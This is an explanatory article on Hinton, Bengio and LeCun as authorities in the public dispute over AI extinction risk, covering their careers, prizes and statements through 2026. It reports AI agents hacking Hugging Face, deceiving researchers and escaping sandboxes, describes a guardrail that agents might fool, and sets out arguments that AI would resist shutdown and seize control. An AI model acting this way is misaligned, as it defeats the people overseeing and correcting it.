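# Celebrity scientists as authorities in the public dispute over AI risk

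## Who are the celebrity scientists in the AI risk dispute?

The public dispute over AI risk is about whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and whether governments should act on that possibility now. Researchers call this possibility existential risk from AI. Much of the discussion concerns superintelligence, which is AI that outperforms the best humans at essentially all intellectual work. Few people can assess the technical arguments themselves, so journalists and politicians often turn to celebrity scientists, whom the general public knows by name and whose statements are news because of who makes them. The best known in this dispute are Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science. Hinton and Bengio consider the danger serious and want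 governments to respond, while LeCun dismisses it.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that pioneers of the field then backed his warning. Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within ten years was not "unreasonable", though he added that such a risk is very hard to estimate. 董 reported that remark for Chinese readers in *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* ("Will AI really destroy humanity?"), along with the news that members of both parties in Washington were promoting bills to restrain AI, while President Trump strongly opposed the calls for regulation. Three weeks after Hinton's interview, LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction and that Anthropic's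 chief executive, Dario Amodei, was "deluded", according to Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

### Deep learning and what the three laureates contributed

In ordinary programming, a person writes out the steps that the computer follows. This works for a payroll but not for recognising a cat, because nobody can write down the rule that separates pictures of cats from all other pictures. In deep learning, the computer instead extracts the pattern from examples, as ACM (2019), the professional society that gives the Turing Award, explained when it announced the prize.

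The computer does this with a neural network, which is made of layers of simple simulated units called neurons. Each connection between two neurons has a number called its weight. A neuron multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and passes a signal on to the next layer. Pixel values go in at one end, and a score for "cat" comes out at the other. The weights start out random, so the score is worthless at first. Training compares the score with the right answer, nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over a very large number of pictures. In symbols, each weight *w* becomes *w* − η·∂*E*/∂*w*, where *E* is the error, ∂*E*/∂*w* measures how much the error changes when that weight changes slightly, and η is a small step size. "Deep" refers to the number of layers. What the network learns is spread across its weights,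 which no person wrote and which people find hard to interpret.

For much of the laureates' careers, most AI researchers thought this approach was a dead end. Hinton started as a graduate student at Edinburgh in 1972, three years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of simple neural networks. The limits applied to networks with a single layer of adjustable weights, but his colleagues took the book as proof that the whole idea was nonsense. In a June 2024 oral history interview for the University of Edinburgh, Hinton recalled promising his supervisor that he would switch to the dominant approach if he had no results in six months, then asking for another six. ACM counts all three laureates among the small group who were still committed to neural networks in the early 2000s.

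Hinton's best-known contribution is to backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to adjust the weights in a neural network. It starts from the error at the output and moves backwards through the layers, so that weights deep inside the network are also corrected. In 1986 Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed that this procedure lets a network learn its own internal representations of the data. Hinton says the idea was mainly Rumelhart's and that others had arrived at similar algorithms earlier. In 2012 he and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, almost halved the error rate in ImageNet, a competition in recognising objects in photographs. That result led most of the field to adopt neural networks.

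The 2012 system was an improved version of a design by LeCun, who had developed convolutional neural networks in the 1980s. Such a network applies the same small feature detector at every position in an image, so it does not have to learn separately what an ear looks like in the top left corner and in the bottom right. LeCun was the first to train one on images of handwritten digits, and the design became an industry standard in computer vision. He also found ways to speed up backpropagation.

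Bengio's most influential work concerns language. In a 2000 paper he represented each word as a long list of numbers, now called a word embedding. Words with related meanings get similar lists, so what a neural network learns about one word carries over to related words. His group later introduced a form of attention, which lets a network weigh how much each part of a text matters for the word it is working on. Today's chatbots rely on a later version of it. Bengio also worked with Ian Goodfellow and others to develop generative adversarial networks, which produce original images.

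The three know one another's work well. LeCun was a postdoctoral researcher under Hinton, and he and Bengio worked together at Bell Labs from the early 1990s. Hinton was the founding director of a Canadian research programme that LeCun and Bengio later directed. They are close colleagues with much the same scientific history, so ignorance of the technology is a poor explanation for either position in their dispute over risk.

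### What the prizes were for

In March 2019, ACM announced that Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio had won the 2018 Turing Award for "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" that had made deep neural networks a critical component of computing. The prize was $1 million, with money from Google, where Hinton then worked. *Neural Net Worth*, a profile of the winners published in Communications of the ACM around the time of the ceremony, touched on the dangers of AI but did not mention extinction. Hinton was worried about autonomous weapons, and LeCun about government surveillance and companies that ignore bias in their algorithms. Bengio had helped to draw up a declaration on responsible AI development.

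Hinton then won the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024, sharing it with John Hopfield of Princeton University. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) gave the prize for "foundational discoveries and inventions" that enable machine learning with neural networks. Two early designs link this work to physics. Hopfield's network assigns an energy to every possible pattern of its nodes, as if the nodes were tiny magnets, and stores pictures by setting the connections so that those pictures have low energy. Given a distorted picture, the network updates its nodes step by step to lower the energy until it settles on the most similar stored picture.

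Hinton built on this with the Boltzmann machine, which he invented with Terrence Sejnowski in 1983. It adds chance by moving among patterns at random, visiting each with a probability proportional to e^(−*E*/*T*), where *E* is now the pattern's energy and *T* acts as temperature. Low-energy patterns turn up most often. Training adjusts the connections until the patterns that turn up resemble the training examples, and the machine can then classify images or generate new ones of the same type. Less than four months before the prize, Hinton told his University of Edinburgh interviewers that Boltzmann machines were "a great idea that never worked that well". A simplified version helped revive the field in the 2000s, but the AI systems now in dispute learn by backpropagation.

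Seven people won the 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering, worth £500,000, for work the Royal Academy of Engineering described as modern machine learning. Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Hopfield won for their work on neural networks, Jensen Huang and Bill Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia for hardware, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University for ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used in the 2012 competition.

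All three of these prizes were for methods that make machines learn, not for work on risk. Two of them honoured Hinton and LeCun together, for achievements on which the two men agree. The announcement of the 2025 prize included a statement of thanks from Hinton, who hoped that the award would encourage future innovators to take on "the challenge of making AI safe". No prize committee has ruled on whether inventing the technology qualifies someone to judge its dangers.

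### The "godfather of AI"

The "godfather" label predates the public alarm over AI risk. A University of Toronto press notice from March 2016, *Geoffrey Hinton* (2016), used "The Godfather of Deep Learning" in its title and was about a researcher who had proved his doubters wrong. Hinton believes the computer scientist Andrew Ng was the first to call him that, and Ng has been happy to take the credit. The label spread to Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun when they shared the Turing Award with Hinton. ACM headed its announcement "Fathers of the Deep Learning Revolution", and within a week Vanian (2019), in *Eye on A.I.*, introduced the three to business readers as the "godfathers of deep learning".

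Later "deep learning" became "AI", a much larger claim. AI research began in the 1950s, and for decades its leading figures worked on symbolic systems, programs that manipulate explicit rules and logical statements. Hinton, whom the press calls the godfather of AI, told his Edinburgh interviewers that in the 1970s neural networks and AI were opposing approaches, and that he had tried without success to stop people from calling neural networks AI.

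After Hinton left Google in 2023 and began to warn about existential risk, the label "godfather" also came to mean a maker alarmed by what he has made. The University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation* introduced him as "suddenly warning" about the technology after a lifetime working on it. When he won the Nobel Prize, Fortune (2024) compared him with J. Robert Oppenheimer and Albert Einstein, who had agonised over the destructive results of atomic research. In November 2026, CBS News's *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* presented Bengio in the same way, as a "godfather" who helped to bring generative AI into the world and now worries about it. Journalists also have a practical reason to write about AI through a profile. Scanlan, writing for the journalism site Nieman Storyboard, asked how the *New Yorker* profile "Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears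 What He's Built" had come about. Its writer thought it would be crazy to try to fit the whole history and philosophy of AI into a single article, but that a profile of Hinton would come close.

In a headline, the label "godfather of AI" gives readers a reason to believe a claim before they know the argument. It can even replace the scientist's name. On 26 September 2026, *Fortune* published *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026). The headline did not name Hinton. Five days later the magazine published Forlini's article, in which the AI "godfather" was LeCun and there was no danger of extinction. Readers who trusted the label would have had to accept two contradictory claims.

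Headlines that invoke a scientist's prestige also tend to drop the scientist's hedges. In November 2026, a headline in the Danish tabloid *B.T.* said a Nobel-winning professor was warning that AI will kill us in three years. In the article itself, *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer*, Sanganee (2026) quoted Hinton in milder words: these things are getting smarter than us, and we should really worry. Similarly, in the summary of 董's article, Hinton puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, whereas in the text he only declines to call 10% unreasonable.

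### Other scientists in the dispute

Several other eminent researchers have taken public positions, though few are as widely known as the three laureates. Among those who take existential risk seriously, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, argues that machines pursuing badly specified goals could escape human control. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, who won the Turing Award in 2000 for work on the theory of computation, has joined Hinton and Bengio in calling for government action on extreme risks. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, leads the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months.

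On the other side, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and has taught machine learning to millions of people online, once compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who studies how far machines fall short of human understanding, argued alongside LeCun against Bengio and Tegmark in a 2023 public debate. Fei-Fei Li is harder to place on either side. She wants human values at the centre of AI development, but also wants policy to rest on science rather than science fiction. She is also called AI's "godmother", as in the BBC's *AI 'godmother' Fei-Fei Li says she is 'proud to be different'*, which reported on her as the only woman among the seven winners of the Queen Elizabeth Prize.

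### Authority and deference

Fame is different from epistemic authority, which a person has when their saying something gives others a reason to believe it. A radiologist unknown outside their hospital may have a great deal of epistemic authority, while a film star may have none. People act on this authority by deferring, which means adopting an expert's view because the expert holds it, without judging the reasons themselves.

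Deferring to an expert is often sensible. A customer who knows nothing about drug interactions is right to believe a pharmacist who tells her not to take two medicines together, because pharmacists train on exactly this kind of question, another pharmacist would almost certainly give the same answer, and mistakes in such advice tend to come to light. Fewer of these reasons apply to a laureate's extinction forecast, since another laureate rejects it and nobody can check it against past cases.

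Hinton knew that a prize can add to a person's standing. On the night of the Nobel announcement, an interviewer asked whether the award would make a difference "in this area", and he replied that it would. "Hopefully it'll make me more credible", he said, referring to his claim that language models really understand what they say. That claim concerns how neural networks process language, a subject close to his life's work. In its introduction to the call, Nobel Prize Outreach's *Geoffrey Hinton* recast his remark as a hope that people would take his fears more seriously.

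## What have Hinton, Bengio and LeCun done in public since 2023?

Since early 2023, Geoffrey Hinton has resigned from Google and become the best-known person warning of existential risk from AI. Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, has founded a non-profit that tries to build a safer kind of AI. Yann LeCun has left his job as chief AI scientist at Meta to start a company, and he still thinks the existential risk is imaginary.

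### Hinton's views before he left Google

Hinton had doubts about advanced AI long before he resigned. The journalist Raffi Khatchadourian met him at a Royal Society conference in London and described Hinton's conversation with the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a 2015 New Yorker profile of Bostrom, who had written a book on the dangers of superintelligence. Hinton told Bostrom that he did not expect AI for decades, "no sooner than 2070", and that political systems would use it to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was then doing the research. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

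Khatchadourian asked Hinton whether people could control such an AI. Hinton compared this to a child controlling its parents. He said a baby can do it because biology has wired the mother to respond, but less intelligent things generally have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. He held this view eight years before his public warnings, but at the time he thought the problem was at least 55 years away.

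In March 2023 Hinton told CBS News that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 years or less, according to the University of Toronto's *CBS News travels to Toronto to explore the future of AI* (2023). He would not completely rule out five years. When the interviewer asked for the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he laughed, put it somewhere between 0% and 100%, and said it was "not inconceivable". He was still working for Google at the time.

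Hinton's estimate continued to fall. By autumn 2023 he thought AI might become smarter than humans in five to 20 years, and in April 2025 he saw "a good chance" of superintelligence in ten years or less, according to PPC Land, a digital marketing news site. The forecasts are for somewhat different things (general-purpose AI in one case, superintelligence in another), so they only roughly show how much his view has changed.

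Hinton's recollection of his earlier timetable also varies. He told CBS News that he had expected 20 to 50 years, while Document Journal's *Geoffrey Hinton has left Google, joining the chorus of industry leaders* (2023) gives 30 to 50. Neither range includes the estimate he gave Bostrom in 2015. He may have shortened his timetable in between without saying so in public, but if he didn't, he changed his mind by more than he remembers.

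### What changed Hinton's mind

In an interview for Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*, Hinton traced the change to a research project that went badly. He wanted to build AI that used less energy, so he tried to make neural networks that learned more like a brain. A human brain runs on about 12 watts, whereas ChatGPT used about a gigawatt-hour of electricity a day by one estimate, though the comparison is a little unfair because ChatGPT was answering millions of people at once. Hinton's networks used less power but also learned less well.

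Hinton decided that the reason was how digital systems share knowledge. Everything a digital network has learned is in its weights, so engineers can run thousands of identical copies, show each one different text, and combine the resulting changes to the weights. Every copy then has what all the others learned. People can't do this, because the connections in one brain are of no use in another. They have to explain things to each other in words, which is slow. Hinton's brain-like networks had the same limitation.

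ChatGPT also surprised Hinton. It could explain why a joke was funny and solve brain teasers, and a few years earlier he had expected such systems to reason far less well. For 50 years he had assumed that the brain would stay ahead of AI for the foreseeable future. "I suddenly decided I was wrong", he told *Toronto Life*.

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia who also advised Google DeepMind, called Hinton's warning a "thunderclap" because people in this debate so rarely change sides. Saying that Hinton changed sides is a bit strong, since his remarks in 2015 were already pessimistic about whether people could control something more intelligent than themselves. The switch he described in an interview with MIT Technology Review, which Fortune (2023) quoted, concerned "whether these things are going to be more intelligent than us".

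### Hinton's resignation from Google

*The New York Times* broke the news of Hinton's departure from Google on 1 May 2023 and ran it on the front page the next day. He was 75 and had overseen the company's research team in Toronto for ten years. The Associated Press' *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023) reports that he told MIT Technology Review he wanted to discuss AI safety without worrying about how it affected Google's business, and could not do so while Google paid him.

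On the day the *Times* story appeared, Hinton wrote on Twitter that its reporter, Cade Metz, had wrongly implied that he left Google so that he could criticise it. He said he had left to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that the company had "acted very responsibly". Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* (2023) includes the full message. Hinton also said that his praise of Google would be more credible once he no longer worked there. But he told *The Guardian* that Google had behaved as responsibly as a company can under capitalism but ultimately answered to its shareholders, The Decoder (2023) reported.

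Hinton also had a more ordinary reason to leave Google. He told MIT Technology Review that at 75 he was "too old to do technical work", a remark repeated in *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*, from Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI. Because he had this other reason, and gave up much less than a mid-career researcher who resigns over safety, his resignation is weaker evidence of how worried he was than many headlines implied.

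Hinton has given differing accounts of whether he regrets his work. The *Times* reported that part of him did. But in the same week he told the *Spectator*, "I don't really have regrets", and explained that the risks had seemed far off until recently (Lazarus, 2023, *The godfather of AI*). In December 2025, Zhao (2025, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*) asked him whether his work had helped push humanity into danger. Hinton said he did not feel very guilty, because without him progress might have come only "a week or two" later.

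### The objection that Hinton kept silent about Timnit Gebru

Some researchers who had criticised AI from inside Google resented the attention Hinton received. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's Ethical AI team, wrote a paper with six colleagues warning that large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, absorb the prejudices in their training text. Google told her to take its employees' names off the paper. She offered to remove hers if the company told her who had criticised the paper and made its review process more open, and said she would otherwise consider resigning. Her job ended within days. She says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned, according to Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023).

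Google later forced out Margaret Mitchell, another leader of the ethics team (no relation to Melanie Mitchell, the sceptic at the Santa Fe Institute). Two days after the news of Hinton's resignation, she said she was upset that he had not spoken out during his decade in a position of power at Google, especially after Gebru's removal. She called it "a privilege" that Hinton could skip over discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography, which were already hurting people, "to worry about something farther off" (O'Brien, 2023, *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*).

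When a CNN interviewer asked Hinton about Gebru's criticisms, he said her concerns were different from his and not "as existentially serious" as machines taking over. He added that it was easier to voice concerns after leaving a company. The answer annoyed people further. When Fast Company asked Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who had organised protests there, about it, she said that women, and Black women in particular, had raised the earliest and most specific concerns about AI, and that people had ignored them until they could say "finally we're hearing it from the father, so it must be true".

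Mohammad Hosseini, a research ethicist at Northwestern University, objected to Hinton's claim to be blowing the whistle. He argued in West Hawaii Today (2023) that a whistleblower would disclose what was happening inside Google, and that Hinton had disclosed nothing. Gebru and her co-authors had also made practical recommendations, such as documenting training data carefully, whereas Hinton was not sure that the problem he described had a solution.

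Hinton told *Rolling Stone* that he had not dealt with Gebru at Google, and that he had decided not to comment on her firing because colleagues he knew well and trusted disagreed about it. He said bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently", but he still considered it a more serious threat that digital intelligence might become much smarter than people and replace them.

The first answer is a reasonable explanation for saying nothing about a personnel dispute, but it does not address Mitchell's wider complaint that a man with Hinton's influence could have drawn attention to the harms Gebru's team was studying. Gebru's case supports Hinton's remark that speaking is easier after leaving, since she spoke up as an employee and lost her job. The episode provides little evidence about whether AI could escape human control, but it shows that Hinton's fame got him attention that others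 at the same company, with earlier and better documented warnings, did not get.

### Hinton as a public figure and Nobel laureate

Within months of resigning, Hinton had received more than a thousand interview requests, and heads of government were asking for his advice. Aaron Brindle, who had handled his press relations at Google, had warned him that joining the doomsayers might overshadow everything else he had done. Hinton told *Toronto Life* that he didn't care about his legacy and that "the best thing you can do with a good reputation is squander it", since nobody can take it with them when they die.

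Hinton was much clearer about the danger than about what to do. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That October he and 23 other experts, including Bengio, called on the leading laboratories to spend a third of their research budgets on making AI safe and ethical. But when an interviewer in Las Vegas asked how to avoid disaster, he admitted he did not know. He wished AI were like climate change, where you can at least tell people to stop burning carbon.

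The Nobel Prize in October 2024 gave Hinton a larger audience. Two months later he told BBC radio that he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years at 10% to 20%. During 2025 he also began proposing that, to prevent this, AI be built with something like maternal instincts, so that it cares about people even after it has become much more intelligent than they are. The idea goes back to 2015, when he told Khatchadourian that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones and gave a baby and its mother as the one exception. Nobody yet knows how to train such an instinct into a machine or check that it is there.

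Journalists now also ask Hinton about other subjects. In June 2026, Callaway (2026) interviewed him for *Scientific American* about the state of American science. He called it dire and blamed President Trump, whose government was attacking the leading universities and making it harder for foreign graduate students to come.

### Hinton's interviews in autumn 2026

Hinton was in the news almost constantly after Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026. On 16 September he addressed a briefing for US senators led by Bernie Sanders (KUAR, *The 'godfather' of AI on where the technology is headed*, 2026). He told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only one year left to regulate AI. On a 6 October podcast he put the time left at one or two years (虎嗅网, *Hinton最新访谈* ["Hinton's latest interview"], 2026).

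By then Hinton was recommending a more definite policy than in 2023. He wants governments to treat advanced AI like new drugs. Before releasing a system, a company would have to collect evidence that it is safe and submit that evidence to independent evaluators. At present companies mostly release a system first and deal with the problems later. Hinton told *The Atlantic* that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel and not like its brakes, Ma reported. He said on the podcast that AI could not really be stopped and that people should not refuse to use it, because it is too valuable in science, medicine and education. He uses it himself. He had recently discussed a 30-year-old idea for an algorithm with GPT, which took minutes to design and run experiments that would once have taken him a week.

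The following week Hinton was arguing with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia and a fellow winner of the Queen Elizabeth Prize, who had attacked his predictions. Hinton responded in *The Guardian* that "we're creating alien beings", and joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

In November Hinton told *The Guardian* that humanity might turn out to have been better off without AI. Booth (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton*, also reported his more specific warning that AI could cause a large-scale incident in 2026 or 2027, such as a temporary blackout of financial or power systems. The public can check this warning by the end of 2027, unlike his remarks on extinction, though he said only that such an incident could happen.

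Later that month Siobhan Kennedy of Channel 4 News asked Hinton whether AI might exterminate mankind, and he said there was "a significant chance of that". He said people could still do a lot to prevent it but were not putting in nearly enough effort. Kennedy wrote in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (2026) that Hinton was glad Anthropic at least talks about the dangers. He was not convinced by its argument for pressing on in case China gets there first.

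Kennedy placed Hinton firmly in the "slow it down, fast" camp, which fits a little awkwardly with the steering wheel metaphor. The two positions are compatible, since a company that has to prove its system safe will release it later, but Hinton has not said how much delay he wants. The audiences of the October podcast and the November interview could easily form different ideas of his policy.

### Bengio's change of course

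In March 2023, more than a month before Hinton resigned, Bengio signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak also signed. Bengio had talked for years about nearer risks of AI, such as job losses, automated weapons and biased data. Unlike Hinton and LeCun, he had never taken a job with a technology giant.

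Bengio told O'Brien in an interview in the week of Hinton's resignation that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns. He thought they differed mainly in temperament, because Hinton was "kind of a pessimistic person" and he was more of an optimist. He thought simply telling people they were doomed would not help. He believed that the latest language models could already pass for human in conversation, at least on the surface, and he worried most that people would exploit this to destabilise democracies, spread disinformation and carry out cyberattacks.

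That is a worry about people misusing AI. Within three weeks Bengio was writing about AI that acts against people on its own. His essay *How Rogue AIs May Arise*, published on his website on 22 May 2023, defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. Such a system might arise because somebody deliberately gives it a destructive goal, or because its designers fail to specify what they want. In June he published a list of questions and answers on catastrophic risk, and in July 2024 he published a long reply to the usual arguments against taking AI safety seriously.

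At the end of May 2023 Bengio told the BBC that he felt "lost" over his life's work. He said he would have put safety ahead of usefulness had he realised how quickly AI would advance. In an essay that August he wrote that he had come across the warnings before but had not taken them to heart, partly, he thought, because researchers want to feel good about their own work. This is a more uncomfortable admission than Hinton's, which is that he misjudged what digital networks could do.

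Bengio has worked more through institutions than Hinton has. He agreed to chair the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence written for governments, and in 2025 he stepped down as scientific director of Mila, the Montreal AI institute he had founded. In June of that year he launched LawZero, a non-profit research organisation, with about $30 million from donors. The name refers to the novelist Isaac Asimov's Zeroth Law of robotics, which ranks above his other laws and forbids a robot to harm humanity or allow it to come to harm.

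### How LawZero hopes to make AI safer

LawZero aims to develop what Bengio calls Scientist AI. Leading AI companies are building agents, systems that pursue goals by taking actions such as running programs or sending emails. Bengio thinks the danger comes from an AI that combines great intelligence with goals of its own, so Scientist AI is supposed to have the intelligence without the goals. It would work out possible explanations for what it observes and estimate how likely a statement is to be true.

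Scientist AI could answer scientific questions, but Bengio also wants to use it as a guardrail for agents built by others. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the proposed action would cause serious harm in that situation. If the estimate exceeds a threshold people have set in advance, the guardrail would block the action. With a threshold of one in a million, for example, it would block a command it estimates to have a one in a thousand chance of shutting down a hospital's computers.

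The guardrail works only if the estimate is accurate. It has to recognise harm in situations unlike any in its training data, even though the agent it is checking may be very capable and may be trying to disguise what the action does. Companies would also have to accept an extra check that slows their agents down. And anybody with an accurate predictor can turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some goal. LawZero's researchers know about these problems, but it is still unclear whether they can solve them.

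Bengio has become more hopeful about the technical side. In January 2026 he told *Fortune* that his work at LawZero had made him much more optimistic about finding a solution. In November he told CBS News that "we're racing towards huge dangers". These statements are consistent if he thinks safe AI is possible but companies are not waiting for it.

### LeCun's opposition while at Meta

LeCun joined Facebook in 2013 to set up its AI research laboratory and later became its chief AI scientist. When Hinton resigned, the Associated Press wrote that LeCun had "taken a more optimistic approach", but his public statements were more dismissive than that. In April 2023 he and Andrew Ng had argued against the proposed six-month pause in an online discussion. In June he told journalists in Paris that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous", and later that month he debated Bengio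 and Tegmark in Toronto.

LeCun continued to dismiss warnings of existential risk from AI for the rest of his time at Meta. In October 2023 he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would leave AI in the hands of a few companies. He believed governments should regulate products that use AI, but not research. A year later he told *The Wall Street Journal* that talk of AI as an existential threat was "complete B.S." He often pointed out that nobody had yet designed a system as smart as a house cat.

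LeCun's position has changed much less than Hinton's or Bengio's. He gave roughly the same assurances in October 2026 as in spring 2023, although AI had become far more capable. An admirer would call this steadiness, though a critic might ask what evidence would change his mind.

### LeCun's departure and AMI Labs

In November 2025 LeCun announced that he would leave Meta at the end of the year to start a company. He was leaving because he disagreed with Meta about how to build AI. The company was putting its money into large language models, which LeCun had argued for years would never reach human-level intelligence. That summer it had also placed a new superintelligence division under Alexandr Wang, an entrepreneur in his twenties. LeCun had always been able to speak freely at Meta, so unlike Hinton, he did not leave in order to do so.

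LeCun chairs his company, AMI Labs (for Advanced Machine Intelligence), which works on what he calls world models. While a language model learns to predict the next word in a text, a world model learns to predict what will happen next in the world, given its present state and a possible action. A robot with a good world model could predict the results of several actions and carry out the best one, even for a task it hadn't been trained on.

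LeCun wants to build machines more capable than today's, and he expects to succeed. He is unconcerned about existential risk partly because he judges current systems too limited to be dangerous, but he must also believe that people will be able to control the more capable systems that follow.

### LeCun's statements in October 2026

LeCun's best-known recent statement is his *Fortune* interview of 1 October 2026. Its headline slightly misquotes him as having "zero concerns" about human extinction. In the article, Forlini uses that phrase to describe LeCun's attitude to a series of incidents in which AI agents had got out of control. He was not worried "at all" about extinction, so the headline still conveys his opinion correctly.

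In the most serious of those incidents, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed their sandboxes, the closed-off computer environments meant to contain them, for being leaky and badly designed. He also said many AI laboratories did not understand the basics of computer security.

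Hinton had discussed the same hack with *The Atlantic* a week earlier. Like LeCun, he thinks the agents were pursuing a goal people had given them, which was to find out how to exploit a software flaw. But he is alarmed that they worked together and deceived the researchers to hide what they had done. He thinks agents may eventually escape any sandbox, while LeCun thinks this one needed to be more secure.

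LeCun also said in the interview that people working on AI safety usually "have an agenda to push", meaning effective altruism, a philosophical movement whose members have long worried about AI. He called the movement "super toxic" and its adherents at AI companies paranoid. He called Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "deluded" and said he was "totally into" an organisation close to the movement, though Amodei denies being an effective altruist. LeCun also said that executives who say AI could kill everyone were frightening the public and running "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

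Eleven days later, at a discussion on industrial AI in Seoul, he explained his reasons more fully. According to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* ("Yann LeCun: AI rule over humanity is science fiction") by 박지은 (2026), he called an AI takeover science fiction because today's AI is not smart enough to control humanity. With proper safety standards, he said, developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft. He also thought AI improves gradually and in many areas at once, so no system could suddenly appear with superhuman powers and take over.

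LeCun said that current systems only reproduce knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. The software exception matters because OpenAI's agents used software to break into Hugging Face.

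## What do the three laureates argue, and where do they disagree?

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all expect people to build machines more intelligent than themselves. They disagree about what such machines would do and whether engineers can control them.

### Hinton's case: digital minds and subgoals

Hinton has argued mostly in interviews, a piece at a time. Put together, his case runs roughly like this:

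1. Digital networks share what they learn far better than brains do, so they will probably become more intelligent than people.
2. A capable system with a goal works out subgoals for itself. Staying in operation and gaining control are useful subgoals for almost any goal.
3. Less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones.
4. The main concern of today's AI systems is to achieve whatever goal people give them, not to look after people.
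5. So unless developers learn to build AI that cares about people, it will probably take control from them, and it may get rid of them.

The claim about sharing is the closest to Hinton's own research. He estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits of information, while copies of a network with a trillion weights can exchange roughly a trillion bits, the equivalent of ten billion sentences, when they combine what they have learned.

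This is a fair comparison of how fast knowledge spreads, but it does not show how intelligent the resulting AI will be. A thousand copies can read a thousand times as much as one, but if they read only human writing, they might level off near the best human writers. Hinton answers that AI can generate its own training material, as Go programs did by playing against themselves. That works best where a computer can check the result, as in Go, mathematics and much of programming. It is less clear how an AI would teach itself work that is harder to check, such as running a hospital.

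In a September 2026 interview with *The Atlantic*, reported by Ma, Hinton illustrated the danger of subgoals with the example of an AI told to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. He said a moderately intelligent agent would conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A really smart one, he said, would work out that people wanted less carbon dioxide to have a better world to live in, so getting rid of them was probably not what they intended.

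Taken alone, this example is not very alarming. An agent capable of killing eight billion people would probably also understand what they meant by the instruction, as Hinton's smarter agent does.

The more serious part of Hinton's argument applies even if an AI asked to stop carbon dioxide from rising understands exactly what people meant. It has a reason to avoid being switched off, because carbon dioxide would then keep rising, and a reason to take over the power grid, because it could then close coal plants sooner. Ministers who want to discuss the plan for another year are an obstacle. The AI might leave everybody alive and comfortable, but people would no longer be making the decisions, and a permanent loss of human control counts as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies. Hinton expects an AI much smarter than people to take control a lot of the time "because that's the way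 to get stuff done".

In a 2019 exchange with LeCun on Facebook, Stuart Russell argued that even a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee could have a reason to disable its off switch. Suppose the robot scores 1 for delivering the coffee, and there is a probability *p* that somebody switches it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 1 − *p*. If it disables the switch, it scores 1 − *c*, where *c* is the penalty its designers set for doing so. The robot does better by disabling the switch whenever *p* is greater than *c*. If there is no penalty, any chance of being switched off makes disabling the switch the better choice.

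LeCun replied that a competent designer would put safeguards into the objective, so he can accept the arithmetic. The dispute is over *c*, and whether anybody knows how to build such a penalty into a network whose weights no person wrote and make it hold in situations the designers never imagined.

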